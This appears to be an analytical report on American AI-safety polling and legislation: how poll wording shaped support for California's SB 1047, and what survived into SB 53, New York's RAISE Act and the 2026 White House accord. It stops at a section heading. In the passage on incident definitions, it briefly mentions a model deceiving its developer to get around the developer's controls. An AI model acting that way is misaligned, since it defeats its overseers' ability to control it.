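All of these changes are within sampling error. Support for a treaty banning autonomous weapons fell from 81% to 74% between the same two surveys, so the method can detect a change.

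This survey is the best available test of whether support for testing holds up after people read arguments for and against it, but it has limitations. The program did not ask for people's views before they read the arguments, so the number who changed their minds is unknown. Support was high afterward, at about the level AIPI found among voters with an opinion. The supporting argument came first in every pair, which could have influenced the ratings in either direction. Respondents also read equal amounts from each side, which seldom happens in a real campaign.

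The survey's subject is a more serious limitation for frontier models. Respondents considered software that rejects loan applications or insurance claims, and the supporting arguments drew on cases in which such software had hurt people. Respondents did not consider whether a general-purpose model could escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon. The Rutgers survey found that Americans most want a human in charge of decisions about people. After a similar exercise about frontier models, support for testing might be higher because the possible harm is greater, or lower because the harm is harder to picture.

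The Program for Public Consultation returned to the subject in 2026, when it surveyed competitive states and congressional districts on 14 policy topics, including AI. *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports that, on every topic, majorities of both parties agreed on most of the policies in every place surveyed. The program had picked policies that had bipartisan support in its earlier surveys, so the result shows that this agreement extends to competitive states and districts, but not that Americans agree on AI policy in general. On average, respondents guessed that federal officials' decisions match what most Americans would decide only 35% of the time.

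### Slower development as the price

The Maryland survey included the downsides of testing in its arguments. Other pollsters have included a downside in the question itself, nearly always slower development. In the Gallup survey, conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% supported maintaining safety rules even if development slowed, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents.

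Vigers and Lall note that the survey did not ask which rules people wanted to keep. The word "maintain" may also have raised support, because it implied that safety rules were already in place and that the alternative was to cut them. Gallup did not ask respondents to choose between safety rules and the United States having a lead in AI. Seventy-nine percent said it was important for the country to have more advanced AI than others, so at least 59% must have wanted both that lead and rules that could slow development.

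In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, most adults accepted slower AI development in return for independent safety standards. In addition, 81% put safety ahead of innovation and 69% said it was important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The story notes that it is unclear how people would rank staying ahead of China against safety.

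In one question, AIPI asked respondents to choose between safety review and faster development. Sixty-nine percent wanted the government to focus more on reviewing advanced models, while 19% wanted it to avoid new review requirements and help American companies develop AI quickly. The question's introduction mentioned staying ahead of foreign competitors. But, as in its question on guardrails, AIPI named dangers such as biological weapons in the option for review and nothing comparable in the other option.

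None of these polls included the length of the delay. Few people would mind waiting a month for a new chatbot, but a year's delay to a model that could speed up cancer research might bother many. The polls also don't show how highly people prioritize testing, which came well behind human review in the Narrative Strategies survey.

### Federal policy in 2026

In May 2026 the White House was ready to sign an executive order on AI security and had invited leading AI executives to the ceremony. It then abruptly postponed the event (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). On June 2 President Trump signed a nearly identical order. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called the order a major change from the administration's earlier hands-off approach and attributed the original draft partly to the release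 of Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company considered too dangerous to offer to the public.

The text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in three steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark for how good AI models are at cyberattack and defense.
2. The director of the National Security Agency uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
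3. Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help design a pathogen would not qualify. Because the benchmarking is classified, the public has no right to see the results, although agencies may share them with developers and researchers. The order sets no consequence for a bad result. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes agencies to require licenses, preclearance or permits for new models, though Congress could still require them.

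JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that Don Beyer, a Democratic co-chair of the Congressional AI Caucus, objected that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful evaluation. AIPI's poll, which began eight days after the signing, suggests that most voters would agree with him. AIPI described voluntary review as companies choosing whether to let the federal government test their models before release, which is close to what Trump had just adopted, and only 22% preferred it to required review. In another question, AIPI still described White House officials as considering an order, so many respondents probably did not know that Trump had already signed one.

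On September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" here means AI, because Trump signed an order the same day replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" in federal use.

The two-page accord has four parts. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behavior during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator should also check the monitoring independently. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Trump called the agreement morally binding and said AI firms should police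 themselves.

Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Clayton may let the industry set up its own organization to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

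The accord set no dates, but on December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance.

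### What companies must do, and what people asked for

As of early December 2026, neither the executive order nor the accord requires an AI company to test a model before release or to let anyone else test it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord nonbinding, and the new deadlines do not make it binding. A company that missed a deadline would break no federal law, though it would risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure, which may matter to a firm that wants federal contracts. Several bills in Congress would make evaluation mandatory, and state laws in California and New York impose some duties.

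The external auditor is the part of the accord closest to what people told pollsters they wanted. If all six companies hire one, most of the leading American developers will have some outside scrutiny within about three months of signing, much faster than Congress usually acts. However, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, while Verasight's respondents supported independent review of the most powerful systems themselves before deployment. An auditor could approve a company's procedures without testing its next model. The auditors also have no deadline, and the company could release that model before they finish.

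Companies are also to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards in place. Those standards are internal, so an auditor may be checking a company against rules the company wrote for itself. This is close to the company-led option that 24% of AIPI's respondents chose. Financial audits are partly similar, since firms pay their own auditors, but the law requires those audits and regulators oversee the auditors.

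Auditors are to report to a committee of the board, and none of the commitments with a deadline requires a company to publish the auditors' findings, either. Public disclosure of test results is tied for the highest support of all the measures in these polls, and it would probably cost companies less than most of the others. It would also let outsiders judge whether the voluntary system was working.

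Supporters of the accord can fairly argue that companies understand their models better than officials do and can change their safety practices faster than Congress can change a law. The Maryland respondents read almost the same argument, including the point that the industry had already volunteered to test its products. Sixty-four percent found it convincing, but 79% still favored a government-run or government-approved test that could keep a program off the market. They were judging software for loans and benefits, not frontier models, but their answers are the closest measure of public opinion on self-regulation after people have heard the case for it.

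The task force could still recommend something stronger. Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force agreed to commission a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects. Its leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate late reporting of incidents. According to the White House, they did not discuss new laws or rules.

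## California's SB 1047, six polls and a veto

Two years before the White House asked AI companies to adopt safeguards like these voluntarily, California's legislature voted to require several of them by law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required safety tests, outside audits and an off switch for the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In the 12 weeks before the veto, pollsters asked voters about the bill at least six times, and the share in favor ranged from 28% to 80%. Opinion is unlikely to have swung that far and back in one summer, so most of the difference probably comes from how the pollsters asked.

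### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered companies that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model (training it further on new data). The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. Serious crimes by a model acting with little human oversight also counted if they did harm on that scale.

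A developer's duties would have come in three stages:

1. Before training a model, it had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could promptly shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests it would run and the conditions under which it would order a shutdown.
2. Before releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.
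3. From 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. It also had to tell the state's attorney general about any safety incident within 72 hours.

SB 1047 would have left the power to shut down a model with its developer. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the model's training and every copy that the developer controlled, but not copies on other people's computers. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) likewise refers to the models that companies "directly control". Developers would have had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would also have had to be able to cut off a customer.

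The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. Fines applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. The bill also protected whistleblowers, planned a public computing cluster for researchers, and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The board's main power was to approve regulations, including yearly updates to the computing threshold.

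### How amendments weakened it

The bill was tougher for most of the summer. The July 3 version, in the California Legislature's *Bill Text*, allowed fines for any violation from 2026, even if no one had been harmed. It required developers to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying, and to send their certifications and safety protocols to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. An Assembly committee had already placed the division under the board, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

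On August 15, after industry pressure, Wiener accepted major amendments. According to Tech Policy Press, the main ones removed the Frontier Model Division, replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, and cut back the attorney general's power to seek fines before any harm. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) calls the change to enforcement the most significant and notes that Anthropic had asked for it. It says the attorney general could now sue only when harm was imminent or had already happened. The final text is a little broader, because it puts that condition on fines but not on court orders, which it lists as a separate remedy.

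Brookings also found that some amendments answered objections to things the bill did not contain. Critics had warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how someone might misuse a model, but perjury requires a deliberate lie. Others said the shutdown rule would end open-source AI, because developers cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded. The bill's text was ambiguous on this point at the time, and the final version made clear that the rule covered only models under the developer's control.

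California voters had opposed several of these changes in early August, when AIPI's *Poll* asked about amendments that Anthropic had proposed. Sixty-nine percent wanted the state to enforce safety standards before harm occurred, while 17% wanted companies to be liable only after a catastrophe. Fifty-six percent wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, and 16% wanted to remove it. Respondents opposed letting companies redact their published safety protocols by 51% to 25%. Within two weeks, the bill had moved toward the minority position on enforcement and the Division, and the final text allowed redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety.

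### Six polls on one bill

AIPI ran three of the six polls alone. It announced the first in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, and The American Prospect reported the result of the third, which came out in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, hired the firm Bold Decision, whose memo is *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024). A progressive nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill hired YouGov and published the result in Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the last poll, whose questions AIPI wrote with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and a critic of the bill.

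| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | July 9 | 1,000 California voters | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| AIPI | August 4–5 | 1,000 California voters | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| Bold Decision for the Chamber of Commerce | August 9–12 | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% support, 46% oppose |
| AIPI | Late August | California voters | 70% support |
| YouGov for Economic Security Project Action | September 11–13 | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | 80% wanted Newsom to sign |
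| AIPI with Dean Ball | September 13–14 | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% support, 25% oppose |

Every sponsor got a result that suited it. YouGov's figure also comes from the whole country, so it says little about Californians in particular.

A real change of opinion cannot be the main explanation for the Chamber's result, because AIPI finished its second poll only four days before Bold Decision began its own, and the bill's text did not change in between. AIPI's results are also more consistent when people who gave no opinion are excluded. Support was then 75% in July, 72% in early August and 71% in the joint poll, compared with 38% in the Chamber's poll.

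### The Chamber's question

Before mentioning SB 1047, Bold Decision told respondents that California had long been a global leader in technology, and that experts thought AI could bring the state $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. California had about 18 million payroll jobs at the time, so 11 million more would have been an increase of roughly 60%. Immediately before the question about the bill, Bold Decision also asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80% said it was very or somewhat important.

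Its main phrases can be compared with the July 3 text, which was still in force during the poll.

| Phrase in the Chamber's question | What the bill provided |
|---|---|
| A "new California state regulatory agency" | A new office, the Frontier Model Division, under a new board |
| The agency would "determine how AI models can be developed" | Developers wrote their own safety protocols and had to consider the Division's guidance |
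| "Small startup companies" would face fines | The main rules covered models that cost over $100 million to train |
| Fines of "tens of millions of dollars" | Up to 10% of the computing cost, or 30% for a repeat violation |
| Fines for ignoring "orders from state bureaucrats" | Fines for breaking the law, after a lawsuit by the attorney general or, on whistleblowing, the labor commissioner |

A Chamber spokeswoman told The American Prospect that the poll question came directly from the bill's language on penalties. That is fair for the size of the fines, which the question got about right. For a model that cost $100 million, the bill's maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

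The claim about startups is much harder to defend. Most people would not call a company that could spend $100 million training one model a small startup, even if it had few employees. According to The American Prospect, no known model had cost that much to train at the time. Startups that fine-tuned other companies' models had somewhat more reason to worry in July, before the August amendments adjusted the threshold to protect them.

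The bill gave no official the power to issue the orders described in the question. A developer could be fined for failing to test its model or follow its own protocol, and a court could order the developer to modify, shut down or delete a model that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. These are serious powers, but the question's wording assigned them to "bureaucrats" and did not mention the court.

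The question also warned that "burdensome regulations" could drive companies and jobs out of California, which was a sincere argument from opponents rather than a description of the bill. The bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not have escaped it just by moving its headquarters. Respondents read no argument in favor and nothing about safety, testing or the harms the bill was meant to prevent. Wiener said the poll described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Even so, fewer than half of respondents opposed the bill, and 26% were neutral.

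### What the supportive questions left out

The full wording of AIPI's July question, given in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), did include opponents' warnings that the bill would harm innovation, create needless red tape, push companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest. These cover most of the harms listed in the Chamber's question. The wording also included opponents' accusation that the bill's supporters were fearmongering, which may have made the opponents sound less reasonable.

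AIPI's description made the bill sound milder than it was. AIPI told respondents that developers would have to conduct safety tests, and would be liable if a model caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. It did not mention the new state office, the penalty of perjury, the size of the fines, or that the bill at that time would have let the attorney general seek fines before any harm occurred.

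In its late-August poll, AIPI described the bill in the same words, although the legislature had amended it heavily. The description was more accurate by then, because most fines now depended on harm or an imminent threat. But the rise in support from 59% to 70% is not evidence that voters liked the amendments, because AIPI did not tell them what had changed. Support may have risen because more people had heard of the bill and formed a view. The share who were unsure was 22% in July and about 10% in early August.

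YouGov's question described the bill as requiring companies building the most powerful AI systems to test them before release, and to add reasonable safeguards if the tests showed that a system could, for example, shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons. Under this description, the attorney general could hold companies accountable if they didn't. The question didn't mention costs, audits or a new state board, and it included no arguments from opponents. Seventy-eight percent supported the bill, slightly fewer than the 80% who wanted Newsom to sign it. David Binder Research had used almost the same description in a California poll conducted in May for another of the bill's sponsors, and found 77% support.

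Across the six polls, support was 28% when voters read only the case against the bill, 59% to 70% when they read arguments from both sides or a more neutral description, and 78% when they read only a favorable description. Compared with the 62% in the joint poll, support was 34 points lower with the Chamber's wording and 16 points higher with YouGov's. Opponents may have had more room to move opinion because most people already liked the idea of safety testing. Some inaccurate claims also helped them, and Bold Decision's preamble about jobs may have mattered as much as the question. None of the published polls assigned wordings at random, so these effects can't be separated.

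AIPI, Bold Decision and YouGov did not tell voters in their questions that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, even though this was supporters' best answer to the worry about startups.

Support for individual provisions was generally higher than support for the bill as a whole. In July, 73% of Californians supported the emergency shutdown capability and 6% opposed it. In early August, 82% supported it. The Frontier Model Division, a new state office, was less popular, with 53% in favor, 13% opposed and 34% unsure. The question format probably explains part of the higher support for provisions, because in July AIPI listed them without arguments, after respondents had already read the case for safety precautions. But in that same format, support for the division was 20 points lower than support for the shutdown capability, which suggests that people liked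 the safeguard more than the institution that would oversee it.

### What the joint poll adds

Ball and AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, were on opposite sides of the debate and wrote their question together, so each could object to the other's loaded phrases. They described the bill as requirements for large AI models, including safety protocols, audits and certification, and mentioned the new state board and the attorney general's power to sue. Their description is the most complete in the six polls and fits the final text well, although it left out the off switch and the size of the fines.

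The poll then put the dispute to the same respondents in two further ways.

| What voters had read | For the bill | Against | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A description and a short argument from each side | 62% | 25% | 68% | 53% |
| Fuller arguments from each side | 54% | 28% | 61% | 46% |
| The names of supporters and opponents, with their arguments | 48% | 33% | 50% | 47% |

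The bill's lead fell from 37 points to 26 and then to 15. Overall, support fell 14 points, opposition rose 8, and the share who took neither side rose 6. The comparison is imperfect because the first question asked about the bill and the others asked which side voters agreed with more, and someone could support a bill while finding the arguments for it weak.

Between the second and third questions, support fell by 11 points among Democrats but barely changed among Republicans. The named critics included Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the US House, and London Breed, the Democratic mayor of San Francisco. The supporters included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, a large union and the *Los Angeles Times*. Many Democrats had presumably assumed that an AI safety bill was their party's cause until they saw who opposed it. The arguments also changed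 between the two questions, so the names may not explain the whole drop.

In a real campaign, voters would have heard these arguments for months, and opponents could have chosen their wording without anyone's agreement. The bill would still have started ahead, by 48% to 33% on the least favorable of the three questions. But if the 19% who were unsure had all voted no, it would have lost by 52% to 48%, the same margin by which Maine rejected background checks. That is close to a worst case for supporters, but it is a more cautious guide to a referendum than the 80% they advertised.

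The polls also contain little evidence that voters would have punished a politician over the bill. In AIPI's July poll, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for a state representative who supported it, 16% said less likely, and 47% said it would make no difference. They answered after a dozen questions about SB 1047, when the bill was probably as prominent in their minds as it would ever be.

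### The legislature, the lobbyists and the veto

The state Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on May 21, before any of the six polls. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved that version the next day by 30 to 9. Over the summer, opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine, while public support as measured by AIPI rose and the bill became weaker.

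The industry's campaign is a more likely explanation for the veto than public opinion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a public effort against the bill and hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and friend of Newsom's, according to The American Prospect. Y Combinator, which funds startups, also hired a lobbyist with close ties to the governor. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto it, and Pelosi came out against the bill a day later.

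The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action sponsored SB 1047, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed it. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in favor. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but said it was not certain.

Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post that draws on anonymous supporters of the bill, attributes the defeat to opponents' much longer experience building political influence. It singles out Ron Conway, an investor who had helped Newsom fight a recall election in 2021 and had apparently lobbied against the bill. The account is plausible, but it comes from the losing side and offers no direct evidence of what persuaded Newsom.

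Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave a different explanation. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said that California-only rules might well be justified. He mainly objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and imposed strict standards on even basic functions if a large model performed them.

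The objection about small models has some basis in the bill's text. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have remained, rising only with inflation. The agency therefore could not have extended the law to a cheap model, however dangerous. Astral Codex Ten replies that nobody was asking for stricter rules on small models and that most critics wanted the opposite. But a quarter of Californians in AIPI's July poll said the bill was not aggressive enough, although the question did not mention small models. The veto left models of every size without the bill's safeguards.

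Supporters needed two thirds of each chamber to override the veto. They had enough votes in the Senate, but in the Assembly they needed 54, six more than had voted for the bill, and the legislature let the deadline pass. Newsom set up a group of experts to advise on new rules, and its work led to SB 53, a narrower law that he signed in 2025.

Both sides used polls as publicity. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) promoted AIPI's first result in July. The Chamber got its figures into Politico's California newsletter just before the final votes but did not at first publish the full results. Economic Security Project Action announced YouGov's 80% while the bill was on Newsom's desk. After the veto, a California State Senate press release quoted one of the sponsors saying that people want their leaders to take action.

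Polling had no visible effect on the outcome. Legislators had backed the bill almost unanimously before most of the polls existed, and then accepted amendments that voters told AIPI they did not want. Newsom mentioned neither polls nor public support in his veto message. He was in his last term as governor, so Californians who disagreed with him could not vote against his re-election.

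## Which provisions became law in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law, a narrower bill by the same senator, mainly requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and the rewritten law closely follows SB 53. Neither law requires an outside audit or an off switch, and neither bans releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

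### What survived the drafting

The table compares four texts: SB 1047, from AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024); SB 53 as signed, from GovBuddy's *SB 53*; RAISE as passed, from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025); and the agreed rewrite of RAISE, from the New York State Senate (2026).

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as signed, with agreed changes |
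|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, "in detail" |
| Incident reporting | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including contractors | Yes, for employees who work on these risks | No | No |
| Third-party audit | Every year | No | No | No |
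| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Liability for damages | Yes, in suits by the state | No | No | No |
| Power to stop release | Ban on release at unreasonable risk, backed by court orders | No | Ban on release at unreasonable risk, backed by court orders | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
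| Covered developers | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Over $100 million spent training such models | Same as SB 53 |

SB 53 lets each large developer decide what its safety framework says. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators, and the developer must follow it. With each new model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. If its framework rules out releasing a model above some level of risk, the state can fine the developer for releasing one anyway, but the act gives the state no power to stop the release. The developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

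Even the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

SB 53 is stricter than its predecessor, SB 1047, in one respect. SB 1047's main fines depended on harm or an imminent threat, but under SB 53 California can fine a large developer that violates its own framework, even if nobody has been hurt.

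The definition of an incident probably matters more than the large difference between the two states' reporting deadlines. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act covered cases in which a model acted without a user's request, or a company's controls failed, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that have already killed or injured someone, or caused harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's final law has the same definition, so its sponsors kept their 72-hour deadline, but it applies to a much shorter list of incidents.

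RAISE has no whistleblower protection, but New York's general labor law already protects workers who report a substantial danger to public safety, so the omission matters less than it seems from the table.

### How California's bill changed

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a working group on frontier models. In its June 2025 report, the group favored transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and drew a parallel with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. In July, Senator Scott Wiener used the group's recommendations to turn SB 53 into a transparency bill, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

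The summer version of SB 53 went further than the final law. It required independent audits from 2030, protected contractors who reported dangers, and allowed fines of up to $10 million. An Assembly committee passed it 10 to 0. On September 5, amendments removed the audits, took contractors out of the whistleblower clause, and cut the maximum fine to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and limited several incident categories to cases of actual harm. According to a California State Assembly analysis, these changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to industry lobbying.

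The working group's advice doesn't explain these cuts. Assembly staff noted that the audit requirement had matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The group had cautioned against basing coverage on company size, because small companies can build risky models. It had also suggested that lawmakers consider broader protection for whistleblowers. The Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further, quoted the working group's warning about company size in their letter.

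Newsom's veto message doesn't explain them either. He had objected that SB 1047 covered models based on their cost and computing power. SB 53 keeps the same computing threshold but replaces the cost test with a revenue test. Perhaps he minded a rough threshold less once the duties attached to it were lighter.

SB 53, the lighter bill, won more votes in the Assembly than SB 1047 had the year before. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records a final Assembly vote of 59 to 7, compared with 48 to 16 for SB 1047. The Senate vote was 29 to 8, almost the same as the year before.

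### How New York's bill changed

The original RAISE Act bill required large developers to hire third-party auditors, but an amendment removed the requirement before the legislature voted, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it afterward. Governor Hochul opened the negotiations by proposing to replace the whole bill with language copied almost word for word from SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, reached a stalemate with her. They eventually won back the 72-hour deadline and a requirement that companies explain in detail how they "handle" risks, rather than how they "approach" them. They lost the ban on unsafe releases and the test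 based on training costs, which would have covered well-funded companies with little revenue.

Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to her memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The objection has some merit, because the original bill required companies to prevent an "unreasonable risk" without defining how much risk was unreasonable. But Hochul could have asked for a definition, and the final law removes the duty instead. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that industry pressure also played a part.

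New York's law includes some provisions that California's lacks. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, that can write rules, including new reporting requirements. Large developers must also file a statement identifying themselves and their major owners before operating a frontier model in the state, or face a fine of $1,000 a day. This is registration rather than licensing, since the law sets no safety test for the filing.

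Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, and the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The original text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, around March 19. Read literally, it may have banned unsafe releases in New York for about a week before the amendments moved the start date to January 1, 2027.

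### Popular provisions that did not survive

AIPI's polls on SB 1047 and Verasight's national survey tested several of these provisions without naming SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so they measure support for individual provisions rather than for the final bills.

| Provision | Poll | Support | In SB 53 and the final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish safety test results | Verasight, US adults, 2026 | 89% | Yes, as summaries |
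| Independent review before release | Verasight, US adults, 2026 | 89% | No |
| Emergency shutdown capability | AIPI, California voters, 2024 | 73% in July, 82% in August | No |
| Federal power to block a risky release | Verasight, US adults, 2026 | 80% | No equivalent state power |
| Enforcement before harm occurs | AIPI, California voters, 2024 | 69% | Yes, with small fines |

Publication and independent review were equally popular, but only publication became law. Enforcement before harm also became law, though it was the least popular of the five provisions. Popularity therefore doesn't distinguish the provisions that passed from those that didn't, although this comparison covers only five provisions and the Verasight questions gave no opposing arguments.

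Whether companies were already doing what a provision required is a better predictor of whether it became law. Both legislatures stated in their findings that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic likewise wrote in support of SB 53 that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Annual outside audits, or a court's power to halt a release, would have gone beyond those practices.

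### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers one explanation for this pattern. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compared how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in power. Culpepper argued that managers succeeded because few voters followed the subject, so politicians had little reason to master it and relied on business for expertise. Managers could then shape the rules by lobbying, sitting on advisory groups and influencing how the press described the issue. When voters pay sustained attention to an issue, politicians have a reason to compete over it, and business loses much of this advantage.

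The last days of SB 53 fit this account well. On September 11, Assembly staff noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had appeared only late the previous week. The Assembly passed the bill the next day. Few voters could have followed the change in the definition of an incident, or New York's negotiation over the word "handle". Newsom was in his last term, but Hochul faced an election in November 2026 and still removed the ban on unsafe releases. Presumably she didn't expect many voters to hold it against her.

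SB 1047 fits Culpepper's theory less well. The bill drew national coverage, celebrity endorsements and at least six polls, and its industry opponents still got their veto. Culpepper measured an issue's prominence largely by newspaper coverage, and by that measure the bill was prominent. The veto is still consistent with the theory if prominence means how much voters care, since AI ranked last among 13 issues in the poll that Bores's organization commissioned in 2026. But then even a widely covered dispute could count as having low prominence, which makes the theory harder to test.

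Culpepper's point about expertise also fits poorly, because lawmakers had an alternative to the industry's view. Newsom had independent advice from academics, and the final bill dropped an audit requirement in line with that advice.

The governors' veto power is a simpler explanation for much of this. Sponsors in both states needed the governor's signature, and California's legislature had just let a veto stand, so a weaker law was better for them than another veto. This accounts for SB 1047 as well as the two later laws, but it doesn't explain why both governors wanted weaker bills. Culpepper's account helps explain that.

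### The case for starting with disclosure

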